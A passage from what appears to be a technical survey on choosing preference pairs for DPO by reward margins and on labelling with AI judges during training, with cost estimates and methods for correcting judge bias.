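| Recipe: the labeller clicked the wrong button | −1.5 | −1.8 |
| Citation: the chosen response contains an invented source | 2.4 | −2.0 |

A filter that requires an external margin of at least 1 keeps the capital, proof and citation pairs. It removes a mislabeled pair and one that provides little training signal. However, it keeps the citation pair despite the invented source, because the reward model that sets the margin scored the response with that source too highly. Raising the threshold to 2.5 would happen to remove that pair too, but not because the filter had detected the invented source.

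Other rules choose differently. Suppose each one keeps two of the five pairs:

| Rule | Pairs kept |
|---|---|
| Largest external margins | Capital, proof |
| Largest implicit margins | Capital, proof |
| Implicit margins closest to zero | Poem, proof |
| Lowest implicit margins, with negative ones counted as lowest | Citation, recipe |
| Largest difference between the absolute external and implicit margins | Proof, capital |

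The third and fourth rules both select pairs with "small" implicit margins, but they choose no pairs in common. The last rule scores the proof pair at 2.6 and the capital pair at 0.5, because the policy already separates the two capitals and has little left to learn from that pair.

### Evidence for easy pairs

In an early result from *Mixed Preference Optimization* (2024), a policy trained with DPO on 20,000 easy pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data earned an average reward of 1.907, compared with 1.859 for one trained on all 80,000 pairs.

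In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed that models trained on different samples of the data learn to separate test pairs in much the same order, which suggests that difficulty is a fairly stable property of a pair. To measure difficulty, they split a dataset into random halves, trained a model with DPO on each half, and computed each model's loss on the pairs in the other half. They did this for three random splits and averaged each pair's three losses. Keeping the pairs with low loss amounts to keeping those with the largest implicit reward margins.

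On UltraFeedback, they kept the easiest half and trained on it from easy to hard. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 27.1% for Mistral 7B and 24.9% for Llama 3 8B, compared with 15.1% and 18.2% for ordinary DPO. The DPO figures come from an earlier paper's runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But they also trained four models on two datasets with matching settings, and training on the easy pairs scored higher every time on the reward model ArmoRM. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones.

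Gao and colleagues think that hard pairs exceed a model's capacity. As evidence, they found that the best share of the data to keep rose with model size, from 64% for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to 71% for one with 7 billion and 81% for one with 14 billion. These figures are rough because they are the peaks of curves fitted to ten runs per model on a dataset of about 7,000 pairs.

Deng and colleagues compared the top, middle and bottom of each ranking. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 pairs at a time and took the external margins from a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the resulting policies, with these win rates:

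| Pairs used for training | Summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Largest external margins | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| External margins near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Most negative external margins | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
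| Largest combined margins | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Training on pairs with margins near zero gave somewhat worse results than training on random pairs, and training on pairs with strongly negative margins gave far worse results. Neither the implicit nor the external margin was reliable alone. Pairs with the largest implicit margins gave worse results than random pairs on summaries, and pairs with the largest external margins gave slightly worse results on dialogue. Combining the two margins helps because they are only weakly correlated.

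In a larger test with Llama 3 8B, Deng and colleagues used the combined margin to select 6,000 pairs, a tenth of the data. Training on these pairs gave length-adjusted win rates 5 to 10 points higher than training on a random tenth in four settings, and 1 to 4 points higher than training on the full dataset. The researchers also filtered the pairs in every round of an iterative pipeline that pairs the current policy's best and worst responses. Training on 5,000 of the 20,000 pairs in each round raised the final win rates by 2 to 4 points. So a pipeline can do without many of its pairs, even when they are formed by maximising one reward model's margin.

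### Evidence for hard pairs

The case for small margins began with work on choosing which pairs to label. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) started from a Llama 3 8B model that had already been trained with one round of DPO. The model generated eight responses to each prompt, and the team calculated the implicit margin of each of the 28 possible pairs. They then sent one pair per prompt to a reward model that stood in for human labellers. Since the pairs had no labels yet, the margins had no sign, and a small margin meant one close to zero.

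Choosing the pair with the smallest reward margin worked better than choosing a random pair, and choosing the pair with the largest margin worked worse than random. Ranking pairs across the whole dataset instead of within each prompt gave the same order. Over three rounds with 5,000 labels each, the policy trained on small-margin pairs kept improving, while the one trained on random pairs improved at first and then declined. With the total number of labels fixed, using more of them in the early rounds was slightly better, probably because a better early policy generates better responses for the later rounds.

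Qi and colleagues applied a similar idea to pairs that already had labels. Their scoring model was the final policy from Dong and colleagues' iterative pipeline, with its checkpoint before preference training as the reference. They kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest implicit margins from each of four datasets and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the Tülu 3 project on them with DPO. The length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

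| Dataset | Lowest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, with human preferences | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The rule beat random selection on all four datasets, but only by about one point, which is close to the noise in this benchmark. Its two clear wins over the full data also call for caution. On Skywork, a random 10% beat the full dataset by 1.5 points, so training on less data accounts for more than half of the rule's gain there.

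Qi and colleagues justify their rule by noting that the DPO gradient gives a pair less weight as its implicit margin grows. But that margin is computed from the policy being trained, and it is zero for every pair at the start of training. They select pairs using margins from a different model, so their argument doesn't show that the selected pairs produce larger updates.

The rule also counts negative margins as the smallest, although the theory excludes them as undesirable. If the scoring model rates the rejected response higher in at least a tenth of the pairs, the rule will keep only such pairs. This seems likely, because Djuhera and colleagues found that a reward model's scores contradicted 20% to 30% of the labels in several public datasets, including UltraFeedback. The rule therefore probably selects pairs like the recipe and the citation in the invented example.

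### Which results really conflict

Sorting the studies by the source of the implicit margin removes some of the contradictions.

| Study | Model that supplies the implicit margin | Margins kept |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | The starting model, trained on the other half of the dataset | Largest |
| Deng and colleagues | A small model trained on a sample of the dataset | Largest, combined with large external margins |
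| Yang and colleagues | The current policy, before labelling | Closest to zero |
| Huang and colleagues | The policy before preference training | Closest to zero, combined with large external margins |
| Qi and colleagues | A separate model trained on other preferences | Lowest, including negative ones |

When the scoring model has trained on other pairs from the same dataset, a large margin means that the pair's label is consistent with those pairs. When the margin comes from the policy before it trains on the pair, a large value means that the policy already separates the two responses. A pair can be consistent with the dataset and still be new to the policy, so one can favour pairs with a large margin under the scoring model and a small margin under the policy.

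The experiments by Huang and colleagues fit this reading. They filtered data scored by ArmoRM down to the top 40% and trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B with SimPO. Selecting pairs with large external margins helped, as did selecting pairs with small implicit margins, and combining the two criteria worked best. The combination beat a random 40% by 2.5 and 6.2 points of length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for the two models, respectively, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard. The main weakness of the combined rule is that the two margins have different scales, so builders have to tune β, the parameter that sets their relative weight. If β is close to zero, the rule selects by external margin alone, and if it is very large, by implicit margin alone.

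The absolute values in the formula protect against scoring errors. In one pair, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2, while the policy preferred the right one by 5.5. Subtracting the signed margins gives 11.7, nearly seven times the average, and ranks the pair among the most valuable in the dataset. Subtracting their absolute values gives 0.7, below the average of 1.3. GPT-4 also agreed more often with the labels of pairs selected using absolute values.

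The conflict between Qi and colleagues and Deng and colleagues is unresolved. On UltraFeedback, Deng and colleagues found that training on the pairs with the most negative implicit margins lowered the win rate from 83% to 37%, whereas Qi and colleagues found that the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins did slightly better than random pairs. One possible reason is that Qi and colleagues' scoring model learned its preferences from other data, so a negative margin might mark a legitimate preference in the dataset that the scorer did not learn, rather than a wrong label. Qi and colleagues also tried two other pairs of scoring models, which changed a reward model's overall accuracy by only about one point. The explanation is untested because nobody has run both selection rules with the same scorer, data and policy.

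### Whether an oracle settles it

In real datasets, narrow margins come with other problems, such as wrong labels and scoring errors. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to isolate difficulty from these problems by assuming access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores are treated as the truth. They defined a pair as easy if the oracle scored its two responses far apart.

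Easy pairs consistently gave better results than hard ones, especially for smaller models. This held for reward model training, DPO, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that grades several attempts at the same prompt against each other. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the training compute. Adding noise to the reward estimates did not remove the advantage.

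This is good evidence for preferring wide external margins. Small implicit margins may still be worth preferring, since a pair can have a large gap in true quality that the current policy hasn't learned yet. The widest gap is also not always best. Xiao and colleagues got worse results from pairing the best and worst responses in a very large pool than from pairing slightly less extreme ones.

*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) defines a hard example as a prompt on which the starting model usually fails, not as a pair with a narrow reward margin, so it does not directly contradict the finding on GRPO. The paper attributes the advantage of hard prompts to GRPO's need for a mix of successful and failed attempts. A hard prompt can supply an easy pair, since a difficult mathematics problem can produce one right answer and one wrong answer with a very wide margin between them.

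### How much label noise explains

Label noise is the simplest reason to avoid pairs with narrow margins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 38% of labels favor the lower-scoring response when the true reward gap is 0.5, compared with 5% when it is 3. At the start of DPO, a pair with a gap of 0.5 therefore pushes the model in the right direction, on average, only about a quarter as strongly as a pair with a gap of 3.

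When a reward model assigns the labels, the higher-scoring response is always labeled as preferred, so this randomness disappears. The model's scores can still be wrong. If the errors in its measured gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the true gaps are spread widely, a measured gap of 0.5 favors the worse response about 31% of the time, and a gap of 3 does so about 0.1% of the time.

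Deng and colleagues show that label noise also makes a model underestimate the reward gap between responses. For example, if the true gap is 1, the better response should win 73% of comparisons. If a random tenth of the labels are reversed, it wins only 68%, and a Bradley–Terry model infers a gap of 0.78. Selecting pairs with wide margins raises the estimate, because the error is more likely to have favoured the chosen response in those pairs. This can raise the estimate too far, so Deng and colleagues recommend regularisation or stopping training early.

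Gao and colleagues argue that noise is not the main cause, because performance did not recover when they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs. But reversal would help only if more than half of those labels were wrong, so it would not help if they were close to random. The team also reports that at least two of the three hardest pairs it examined had wrong labels. Pairs near the point where performance began to fall had correct labels but required long arithmetic or translation from Japanese to Filipino, which fits the capacity explanation better. Both causes probably contribute, at different levels of difficulty.

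Noise can't explain everything, since Wibisono and colleagues found an advantage for easy pairs even with an oracle. The difference between training a reward model and training a policy explains little, because the same study found the advantage in both. The rule tested by Qi and colleagues beat random selection for both purposes, but it did less well against the full data for reward models than for DPO. Reward models trained on their subsets beat those trained on the full data for one of four datasets on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. With DPO, the subsets beat the full data for three of the four.

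It matters more whether selection happens before or after labelling. Before labelling, a margin near zero means that the model can't predict which response will be preferred, so a reliable label may teach it something, though the limits on near-ties from classical design still apply. Once a pair has been labelled, a low margin is a reason to doubt the label.

The results from Yang and colleagues depend on how they labelled pairs and measured margins. A fixed reward model stood in for human labellers and always gave the same answer, even on close calls where people would differ. The implicit margins were also poor predictors of its choices. The policy agreed with the labeller on only 61% to 63% of the pairs with the largest margins, compared with 54% to 55% of those with the smallest. Small margins therefore marked pairs that the policy hadn't learned, many of which may have had clear differences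 in quality. People might find small-margin pairs harder to judge, and the team notes that it did not count this in the cost of labelling.

### Using hard pairs differently

A builder who distrusts the labels on hard pairs can still train on the chosen responses. MixDPO, the method in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026), sorts pairs by score margin and uses ordinary DPO for most of them. For the hardest pairs, those with the smallest margins, it switches to supervised training, which raises the probability of the chosen response and ignores the rejected one. DPO would push the rejected response down, which there is little reason to do when both answers are good and nearly tied.

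The results were best when the hardest 10% of pairs, about 7,400 of them, received the supervised loss. Scores fell steeply when a higher threshold applied that loss to more pairs. The method also depends on the chosen responses in hard pairs being good. If both responses in a near-tie are bad, the supervised loss still trains the policy on a bad example, so a builder should check the chosen response's score as well as the margin.

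Another option is to keep every pair but change how much each one counts. *DA-DPO* (2026), a method for models that handle images as well as text, sets β for each pair according to its estimated difficulty, which reduces overfitting on the easy pairs.

A reward margin also doesn't measure how many other things differ between two responses. Suppose one pair differs only in a corrected fact, while another differs in the same fact plus length, tone and formatting. Both might have a margin of 2, but the second pair also trains the policy to imitate the chosen response's style. The distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM), a metric from 2025, addresses this by favouring pairs with a large reward margin and a small distance between the responses. It should help where the responses differ in irrelevant habits, as they did in Curci and colleagues' data from single pairs of models. But some real improvements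 need a complete rewrite. A correct proof that takes a different approach from the flawed one will be worded very differently, and a distance penalty would lower that pair's score.

### Auditing existing datasets

Margins can also reveal problems in downloaded data. Djuhera and colleagues used a reward model to score both responses in every pair from five public datasets. In TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the chosen response scored higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Agreement was higher in the fifth, a code dataset, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easier to recognise. A second reward model gave similar results.

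A label can be valid even when the reward model disagrees with it. If labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model and the typical reward gap is about 1, even a perfect reward model would agree with only 73% of their labels. Dropping every disagreement from a human-labelled dataset would therefore remove some valid judgments, including any human preferences the reward model has missed.

Most margins in HelpSteer were close to zero, and training on it raised the average benchmark scores of the two main models by less than half a point, compared with 3 to 4 points for TuluDPO. Clean labels alone don't guarantee a large gain. The code dataset had the best agreement, but it covers a single skill, so it added only 0.1 points for the Llama model and 1.6 for the Qwen model.

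Djuhera and colleagues built UltraMix from these datasets using quality filters and a lenient margin rule, which only required the chosen response to score higher than the rejected one. UltraMix has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, but raised the average scores of the same two models by a further 2.1 and 2.5 points. In separate tests, no single filter was enough. A margin threshold of zero is therefore a reasonable first check on a public dataset, though these results don't show how much of the gain comes from it.

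### Signs that a filter is wrong

A filtered dataset should be compared with a random subset of the same size, because filtering changes the amount of data as well as its content. When Qi and colleagues filtered the Skywork data down to 10%, their reward model's accuracy on reasoning fell from 83.5% to 61.4%. A random 10% reached only 63.4%, so most of the loss came from having less data. Results can also change sharply with the share of pairs kept. On SHP, the same filtering rule gave an overall accuracy of 70.6% with 10% of the pairs and 62.8% with 5%.

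A model can improve on chat benchmarks while getting worse at other skills. Training Mistral 7B on the easiest half of UltraFeedback nearly doubled its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, but it scored 14.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 30.4% after ordinary DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute this partly to missing mathematics examples and partly to correct answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. A builder who sees such a drop should first check which tasks the filter removed.

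Training loss can fall quickly even when a policy is learning the wrong preferences. Deng and colleagues found that the loss fell about as quickly on pairs with strongly negative margins as on pairs with strongly positive ones, even though the negative-margin pairs produced far worse policies. A policy can learn a wrong preference as easily as a right one if the wrong labels are consistent.

Filters may also select for length. The chosen responses that Qi and colleagues kept from Skywork averaged 2,198 tokens, compared with 2,057 in the full dataset. To test how much length mattered, they trained another reward model on the longest 10% of pairs. It achieved just over a quarter of their rule's gain over random selection. A length baseline takes little compute to run, and if it nearly matches a margin filter, the margins are adding little.

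The last check is to score the kept pairs with a second reward model. Deng and colleagues found that the pairs with the widest margins under one strong reward model were often ambiguous under another with similar benchmark accuracy. If the second model gives many of the kept pairs margins near zero, the filter is selecting for the first model's quirks. A person should also read some pairs on either side of the threshold, since pairs with wrong labels and pairs with correct but demanding answers can have the same margin.

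## Labelling with AI judges while the model trains

An AI judge can compare two responses in seconds, often for a few cents or less. A pipeline can therefore label new responses from the current policy at every training step, instead of filtering human labels on older text. Builders have less need to ration labels, but the judge's mistakes enter the training data as quickly as its correct judgments.

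### One step of online AI feedback

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the basic loop. For each prompt, the pipeline samples two responses from the current policy. A judge picks the better one, the pipeline applies the DPO loss to the pair, and the updated policy writes the next two responses. In most of the experiments, the policy was the smallest model in Google's PaLM 2 family and the judge was the largest. Each step used 128 prompts.

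The team took its judging instructions from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of human and AI feedback. The judge has to answer "1" or "2", and the pipeline records the probability the judge assigns to each. Because judges tend to favour a response for its position, the pipeline runs the judge again with the responses swapped and averages the results. If the judge gives response A a probability of 80% when A comes first and 60% when it comes second, A scores 70% and becomes the chosen response.

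The policy affects which responses are sampled, and therefore which one the judge prefers, so in principle the gradient should also account for this effect. Guo and colleagues ignore it and treat each labelled pair as fixed data, which lets them use the ordinary DPO loss.

The two responses are random samples from a changing policy, so the loop is model-driven but involves no query selection.

### How online feedback compares with offline training

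Guo and colleagues compared this loop with ordinary DPO on existing human-labelled pairs, most of whose responses came from other models. Human raters then compared the two trained policies:

| Task | Online better | Tie | Offline better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 64% | 29% | 8% |
| Helpful dialogue | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| Harmless dialogue | 60% | 36% | 4% |

On summaries, the offline policy's win rate against the starting model dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, a sign of overfitting. The online policy kept improving and overtook it after about 4,000 steps. Online training also outperformed offline training with two other loss functions in place of DPO's.

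The online runs changed both the responses and the labeller, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. Further runs on summaries with smaller judges offer a clue. Another model, Gemini Pro, compared the resulting policies with the offline one:

| Judge used in online training | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against offline DPO |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS, the same size as the policy | 82% | 36% |
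| PaLM 2 S | 87% | 47% |
| PaLM 2 L | 95% | 82% |

With the smallest judge, online training improved the policy but performed worse than offline training on human labels, so fresh responses did not make up for the weak judge.

A good judge also works less well through a reward model trained on its labels than when it judges responses directly. When Guo and colleagues replaced the large judge with a fixed reward model trained on its labels for older responses, the resulting policy won less than 30% of comparisons with the policy trained using the judge directly. The reward model may have been out of date, or it may have learned the judge's preferences imperfectly. Lee and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction when they had a small judge score responses during reinforcement learning instead of training a reward model on its labels. People preferred summaries from the policy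 trained with direct scores 60% of the time.

The online policy also wrote longer responses, which both people and AI judges tend to favour. Its summaries still received higher human ratings than the other policies' summaries of similar length. Length can also be corrected by changing the judge's instructions. Asking the judge to favour helpful and very short answers cut the average response from about 120 tokens to about 40, but human quality ratings fell from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5, just above the starting model's 3.19. Changing the goal in this way with human labels would require a new dataset.

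### What a run costs

Let $T$ be the number of training steps and $B$ the number of prompts per step. For each prompt, the pipeline generates $N$ responses at a cost of $g$ each, scores them with a reward model at a cost of $s$ each, and buys $K$ labels at a price of $\ell$ each. Apart from the computation for updating the policy, the run costs

$$C = TB\,\big(N(g+s) + K\ell\big)$$

The label price was once by far the largest of these numbers. In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that comparing two summaries cost $0.67 with a person and $0.06 with GPT-4. The human figure was based on 304 words of reading at Google Cloud's rate of about $0.11 per 50 words. The AI figure covered two passes, one for each order of the summaries, each with 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens. At the autumn 2026 prices on Anthropic's *Pricing* page, the same tokens would cost about $0.009 with Claude Opus 5.5.

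Chat responses are usually longer than those summaries. The estimates here are for an illustrative run of 1,000 steps with 64 prompts per step, 200 tokens per prompt and 500 tokens per response. The judge also reads 300 tokens of instructions, writes 500 tokens of reasoning, and compares each pair in both orders. Anthropic's rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 stand in for the cost of running a policy. At those rates, generating a response costs $0.0027. Scoring it costs $0.0007, based on the same model's input rate for reading the prompt and response. A person would have to read about 900 words per pair, which would cost about $2 at the 2023 rate.

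One version of the run generates two responses per prompt and labels all 64,000 pairs, with no reward model. The other generates 16 responses per prompt, scores them all and selects one pair. If selection makes each label twice as useful, which is a generous assumption, the second version needs only 32,000 prompts.

| Labeller | Price per label | Random pairs, 64,000 labels | Selected pairs, 32,000 labels |
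|---|---|---|---|
| Person, at the 2023 rate | $2.00 | $128,000 | $66,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.064 | $4,400 | $3,800 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.032 | $2,400 | $2,800 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.008 | $900 | $2,000 |

The Fable price comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. Selection saves $62,000 with human labels. With Opus 5.5, it costs more than it saves, and with Haiku it more than doubles the bill, because generating and scoring 16 responses costs more than the label. Under these assumptions, selection saves money only if a label costs more than about 4.4 cents. The threshold would be lower for a builder who runs a small policy cheaply or who already needs the 16 responses for best-versus-worst pairing.

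Labels can become the main expense again if a pipeline needs many per prompt. Sixteen responses form 120 pairs, and having Opus 5.5 judge every pair for all 64,000 prompts would cost about $246,000. Long reasoning can also make labels expensive. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains a model to write plans for alignment research, using Claude Opus 4.5 as an expert judge with up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning. At Opus 5.5's price, that much reasoning would cost $0.64, almost as much as a human label in 2023. The paper treats training directly on the expert's scores as impractical and instead uses the expert's written feedback to guide a cheaper reward model.

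Gleave and Irving estimate that comparing summaries takes five minutes per comparison. At that rate, 64 people working in parallel would need 83 hours to label the 1,000 steps, and the policy would wait five minutes before each update. Anthropic charges half price for requests that don't need an immediate answer, which suits a pipeline that labels in large rounds better than one that updates the policy after every 64 prompts.

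### When the judge becomes the limit

Collecting more cheap labels reduces random noise but not consistent error. The Manning edition of Lambert's book gives the rule of thumb that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while AI-generated data have low noise and high bias. If people choose the better of two responses 70% of the time, labels from many people will show which one is better, but an AI judge that always prefers the worse response will be wrong however many labels the pipeline collects from it.

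Asking the judge the same question repeatedly can even make the labels worse. Lee and colleagues sampled 16 lines of reasoning from their judge for each pair of summaries and averaged the verdicts. Agreement with human labels fell from 78% to 73% at the highest level of randomness they tried. Using a larger judge did improve agreement, which rose from 63% of pairs with the smallest PaLM 2 model to 74% with the middle one and 78% with the largest.

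These figures may overstate how well a judge does on difficult pairs. Lee and colleagues kept only the summary pairs for which a human labeller had reported high confidence. They compared the judge's 78% with an estimated 73% to 77% agreement between people, but that estimate came from the original dataset rather than this easier subset. A rule that selects near-ties would send the judge the kind of pair the test excluded.

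Even so, policies trained on the judge's labels did well. Human raters preferred them to policies trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Neither difference was significant. In a third task, raters found 88% of responses harmless when the policy was trained on the judge's labels, compared with 76% when it was trained on human labels.

The labels also depend on whether the AI judge scores responses individually or compares them. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Direct Advantage Regression* that AI scores for individual responses agreed with human preferences more often than AI comparisons did, though people usually find comparing easier than scoring. A policy trained on the scores also outperformed one trained with Guo and colleagues' online loop.

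### Sending doubtful pairs to a stronger judge

A pipeline can reserve a strong judge for pairs where the reward model is uncertain. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a fast reward model to label most pairs and send the rest to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model.

Their reward model takes both responses as input and predicts which one people would prefer. They avoided scoring responses separately because two reward models can give the same response very different scores and still rank every pair the same way, so differences between the models' scores are a poor measure of uncertainty about preferences.

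The final layer represents each pair as a vector $\phi$. After training, the team computes

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top, \qquad u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}$$

The sum runs over the training pairs, $p_i$ is the predicted chance that the first response wins, and $\tau$ and $\lambda$ are positive constants. The first expression is the information matrix from classical design plus a small starting term, applied to features that a network has learned. The uncertainty $u$ is therefore high when a new pair is unlike the training pairs.

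The pipeline uses the reward model's prediction when $u$ is below a threshold and sends the pair to the judge when $u$ is above it. The judge can choose either response or declare a tie. Closely matched responses deliberately don't raise $u$ by themselves, because a stronger judge can't settle a question on which people are split.

Xu and colleagues trained the reward model on 6,766 human-labelled pairs and tested the rule on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, whose pairs include misleading differences in style. They compared the rule with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge.

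| Share of pairs sent to the judge | RewardBench, by uncertainty | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, by uncertainty | RM-Bench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 9–11% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 24–27% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 43–44% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending 43% of pairs to the judge gave most of the improvement of sending them all. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, but routing by uncertainty was still more accurate than random routing for the same running time. It reached 89.2% in 245 seconds, whereas random routing needed 361 seconds to reach 88.2%. The reward model alone took 107 seconds and the judge alone took 1,113.

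This uncertainty estimate was more useful than the ensembles that Gleave and Irving tested. The task may have been easier, though, because the estimate is designed to detect unfamiliar pairs, and both benchmarks differ from the small training set. It would still miss in-distribution pairs that the reward model confidently gets wrong.

The benefit was smaller when the team used the labels to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Without the judge, reinforcement learning raised the model's Arena-Hard win rate from 24.5% to 28.1%. Sending the most uncertain 18% of pairs to the judge raised it to 29.8%, compared with 28.5% for a similar number of random pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rates were 25.4% without the judge, 26.5% with uncertainty routing and 26.0% with random routing. Two other runs with random routing did worse on Arena-Hard than the run without a judge, so differences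 of about a percentage point may be noise.

The pipeline used the judge's answers to update the policy but didn't add them to the reward model's training data. Xu and colleagues suggest adding them as an extension, which would turn routing into full query selection. It would also train the reward model on the judge's answers for an unusual set of pairs.

### How selection exposes a judge's bias

An AI judge can look reliable on ordinary pairs but give misleading labels on the pairs that a selection rule chooses. Suppose people value accuracy and dislike padding, while the judge's scores reflect accuracy but not padding. Each pair contains an accurate response and a less accurate one.

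| Pair | People who prefer the accurate response | Judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The accurate response is padded | 60% | 70% |
| The accurate response is concise | 80% | 70% |

If both kinds of pair are equally common, the judge is perfectly calibrated, because people choose a response 70% of the time when the judge gives it a 70% chance. But a rule that selects near-ties will favour the first kind, where the judge always overstates the preference for accuracy by 10 points. A reward model that learns from these labels without correcting them will learn a score gap of 0.85 instead of the true gap of 0.41.

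Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, describe this effect with the quantity

$$b = \mathbb{E}\big[(q - p)\,X\big]$$

Here $q$ is the judge's probability that the first response wins, $p$ is the human probability, and $X$ is the vector of feature differences between the responses. In the example, if the accurate response comes first and has an accuracy advantage of 1, the accuracy entry of $b$ is 0 on ordinary pairs, because errors of +0.1 and −0.1 cancel. If 80% of the selected pairs have the +0.1 error, the entry rises to 0.06, even though the judge hasn't changed.

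Even without selection, a calibrated judge can still be biased on some features. In both kinds of pair, the judge overrates the more padded response, so these errors don't cancel. A reward model trained on the judge's labels would learn that people don't mind padding.

### Designing comparisons around the bias

Du and colleagues estimate human preferences and the judge's bias together. They assume that

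$$P_{\text{human}} = \sigma(X^\top\theta), \qquad P_{\text{judge}} = \sigma(X^\top\theta + W^\top a)$$

The weights $\theta$ represent what people value. The vector $W$ contains features that may influence the judge's labels independently of what people value, and $a$ measures how strongly they do. Human labels provide information only about $\theta$, while judge labels reflect both $\theta$ and $a$.

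Some of the information in the judge's labels therefore goes into estimating its bias. Let $A$ be the information about $\theta$ from all the labels if the bias were known, $D$ the information about $a$, and $C$ the part of the information matrix that links the two. What remains for learning human preferences is

$$I_{\text{eff}} = A - C D^{-1} C^\top$$

Suppose the only unknowns are how much people value accuracy and how much more weight the judge gives padding than people do. A pipeline has 100 judge labels, each providing 0.2 units of information, and the responses in every pair differ by one unit in accuracy and one in padding. With no human labels, $A$ and $D$ are both 20.

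| Pairs in which the accurate response is the padded one | $C$ | Information left about accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 0 | 20 |
| 80 of 100 | 12 | 12.8 |
| 100 of 100 | 20 | 0 |

In the last row, the judge could be choosing the accurate responses because they are accurate or because they are padded, and more labels of the same kind won't show which. The pipeline's only information about accuracy would be the two units added by ten human labels on the same pairs. The same term $C$ also determines how much a small change in the judge's bias affects $b$, so avoiding pairs that mix the two explanations reduces both problems.

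The method built on this formula, nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD), also discounts errors in $\theta$ that hardly change the policy's choice of responses. NAOD first gives every candidate pair a fractional weight and adjusts the weights to minimise the expected loss in policy quality. It then selects the pairs with the largest weights and swaps pairs in and out as long as this improves the result. All of this happens before the judge labels the new pairs.

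Du and colleagues tested NAOD on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, using stored verdicts from 17 judges. They tried 15 combinations of 32 to 512 new human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels, and repeated each on 15 random splits of the data. The main measure was policy regret, the loss from following the estimated preferences instead of a reference model of human preferences.

| How the pipeline chose pairs for the judge | Mean regret, in thousandths | Accuracy on unseen human choices |
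|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| No judge labels, only new human labels | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Most uncertain outcome | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Matched design, without the bias adjustment | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD's mean regret was 29.1% lower than the matched design's, which used the same policy weighting and final estimate but ignored the bias when choosing pairs. NAOD did better than the matched design in 14 of the 15 splits. Its mean regret was also 18.9% lower than that of D-optimal selection. Choosing the most uncertain outcomes was worse than random selection and even worse than adding no labels, which is consistent with the danger in the padding example. Human labels alone probably did poorly because the samples were small, with only 32 labels in some runs.

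These percentages concern a small quantity, and NAOD predicted unseen human choices only 0.06 percentage points more accurately than the matched design and 0.05 points more accurately than random selection. The regret figures depend on a reference model fitted to earlier human labels, and the experiment didn't train a language model on the results. NAOD's advantage over the matched design shrank as the number of judge labels grew, so it seems most useful when even judge labels are limited.

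NAOD also has to know which features may bias the judge, and it learns them from past comparisons that both people and the judge have labelled. With $n$ new judge labels and $m$ past comparisons, the expected loss is approximately

$$\frac{\Phi}{n} + \frac{C_P}{m}$$

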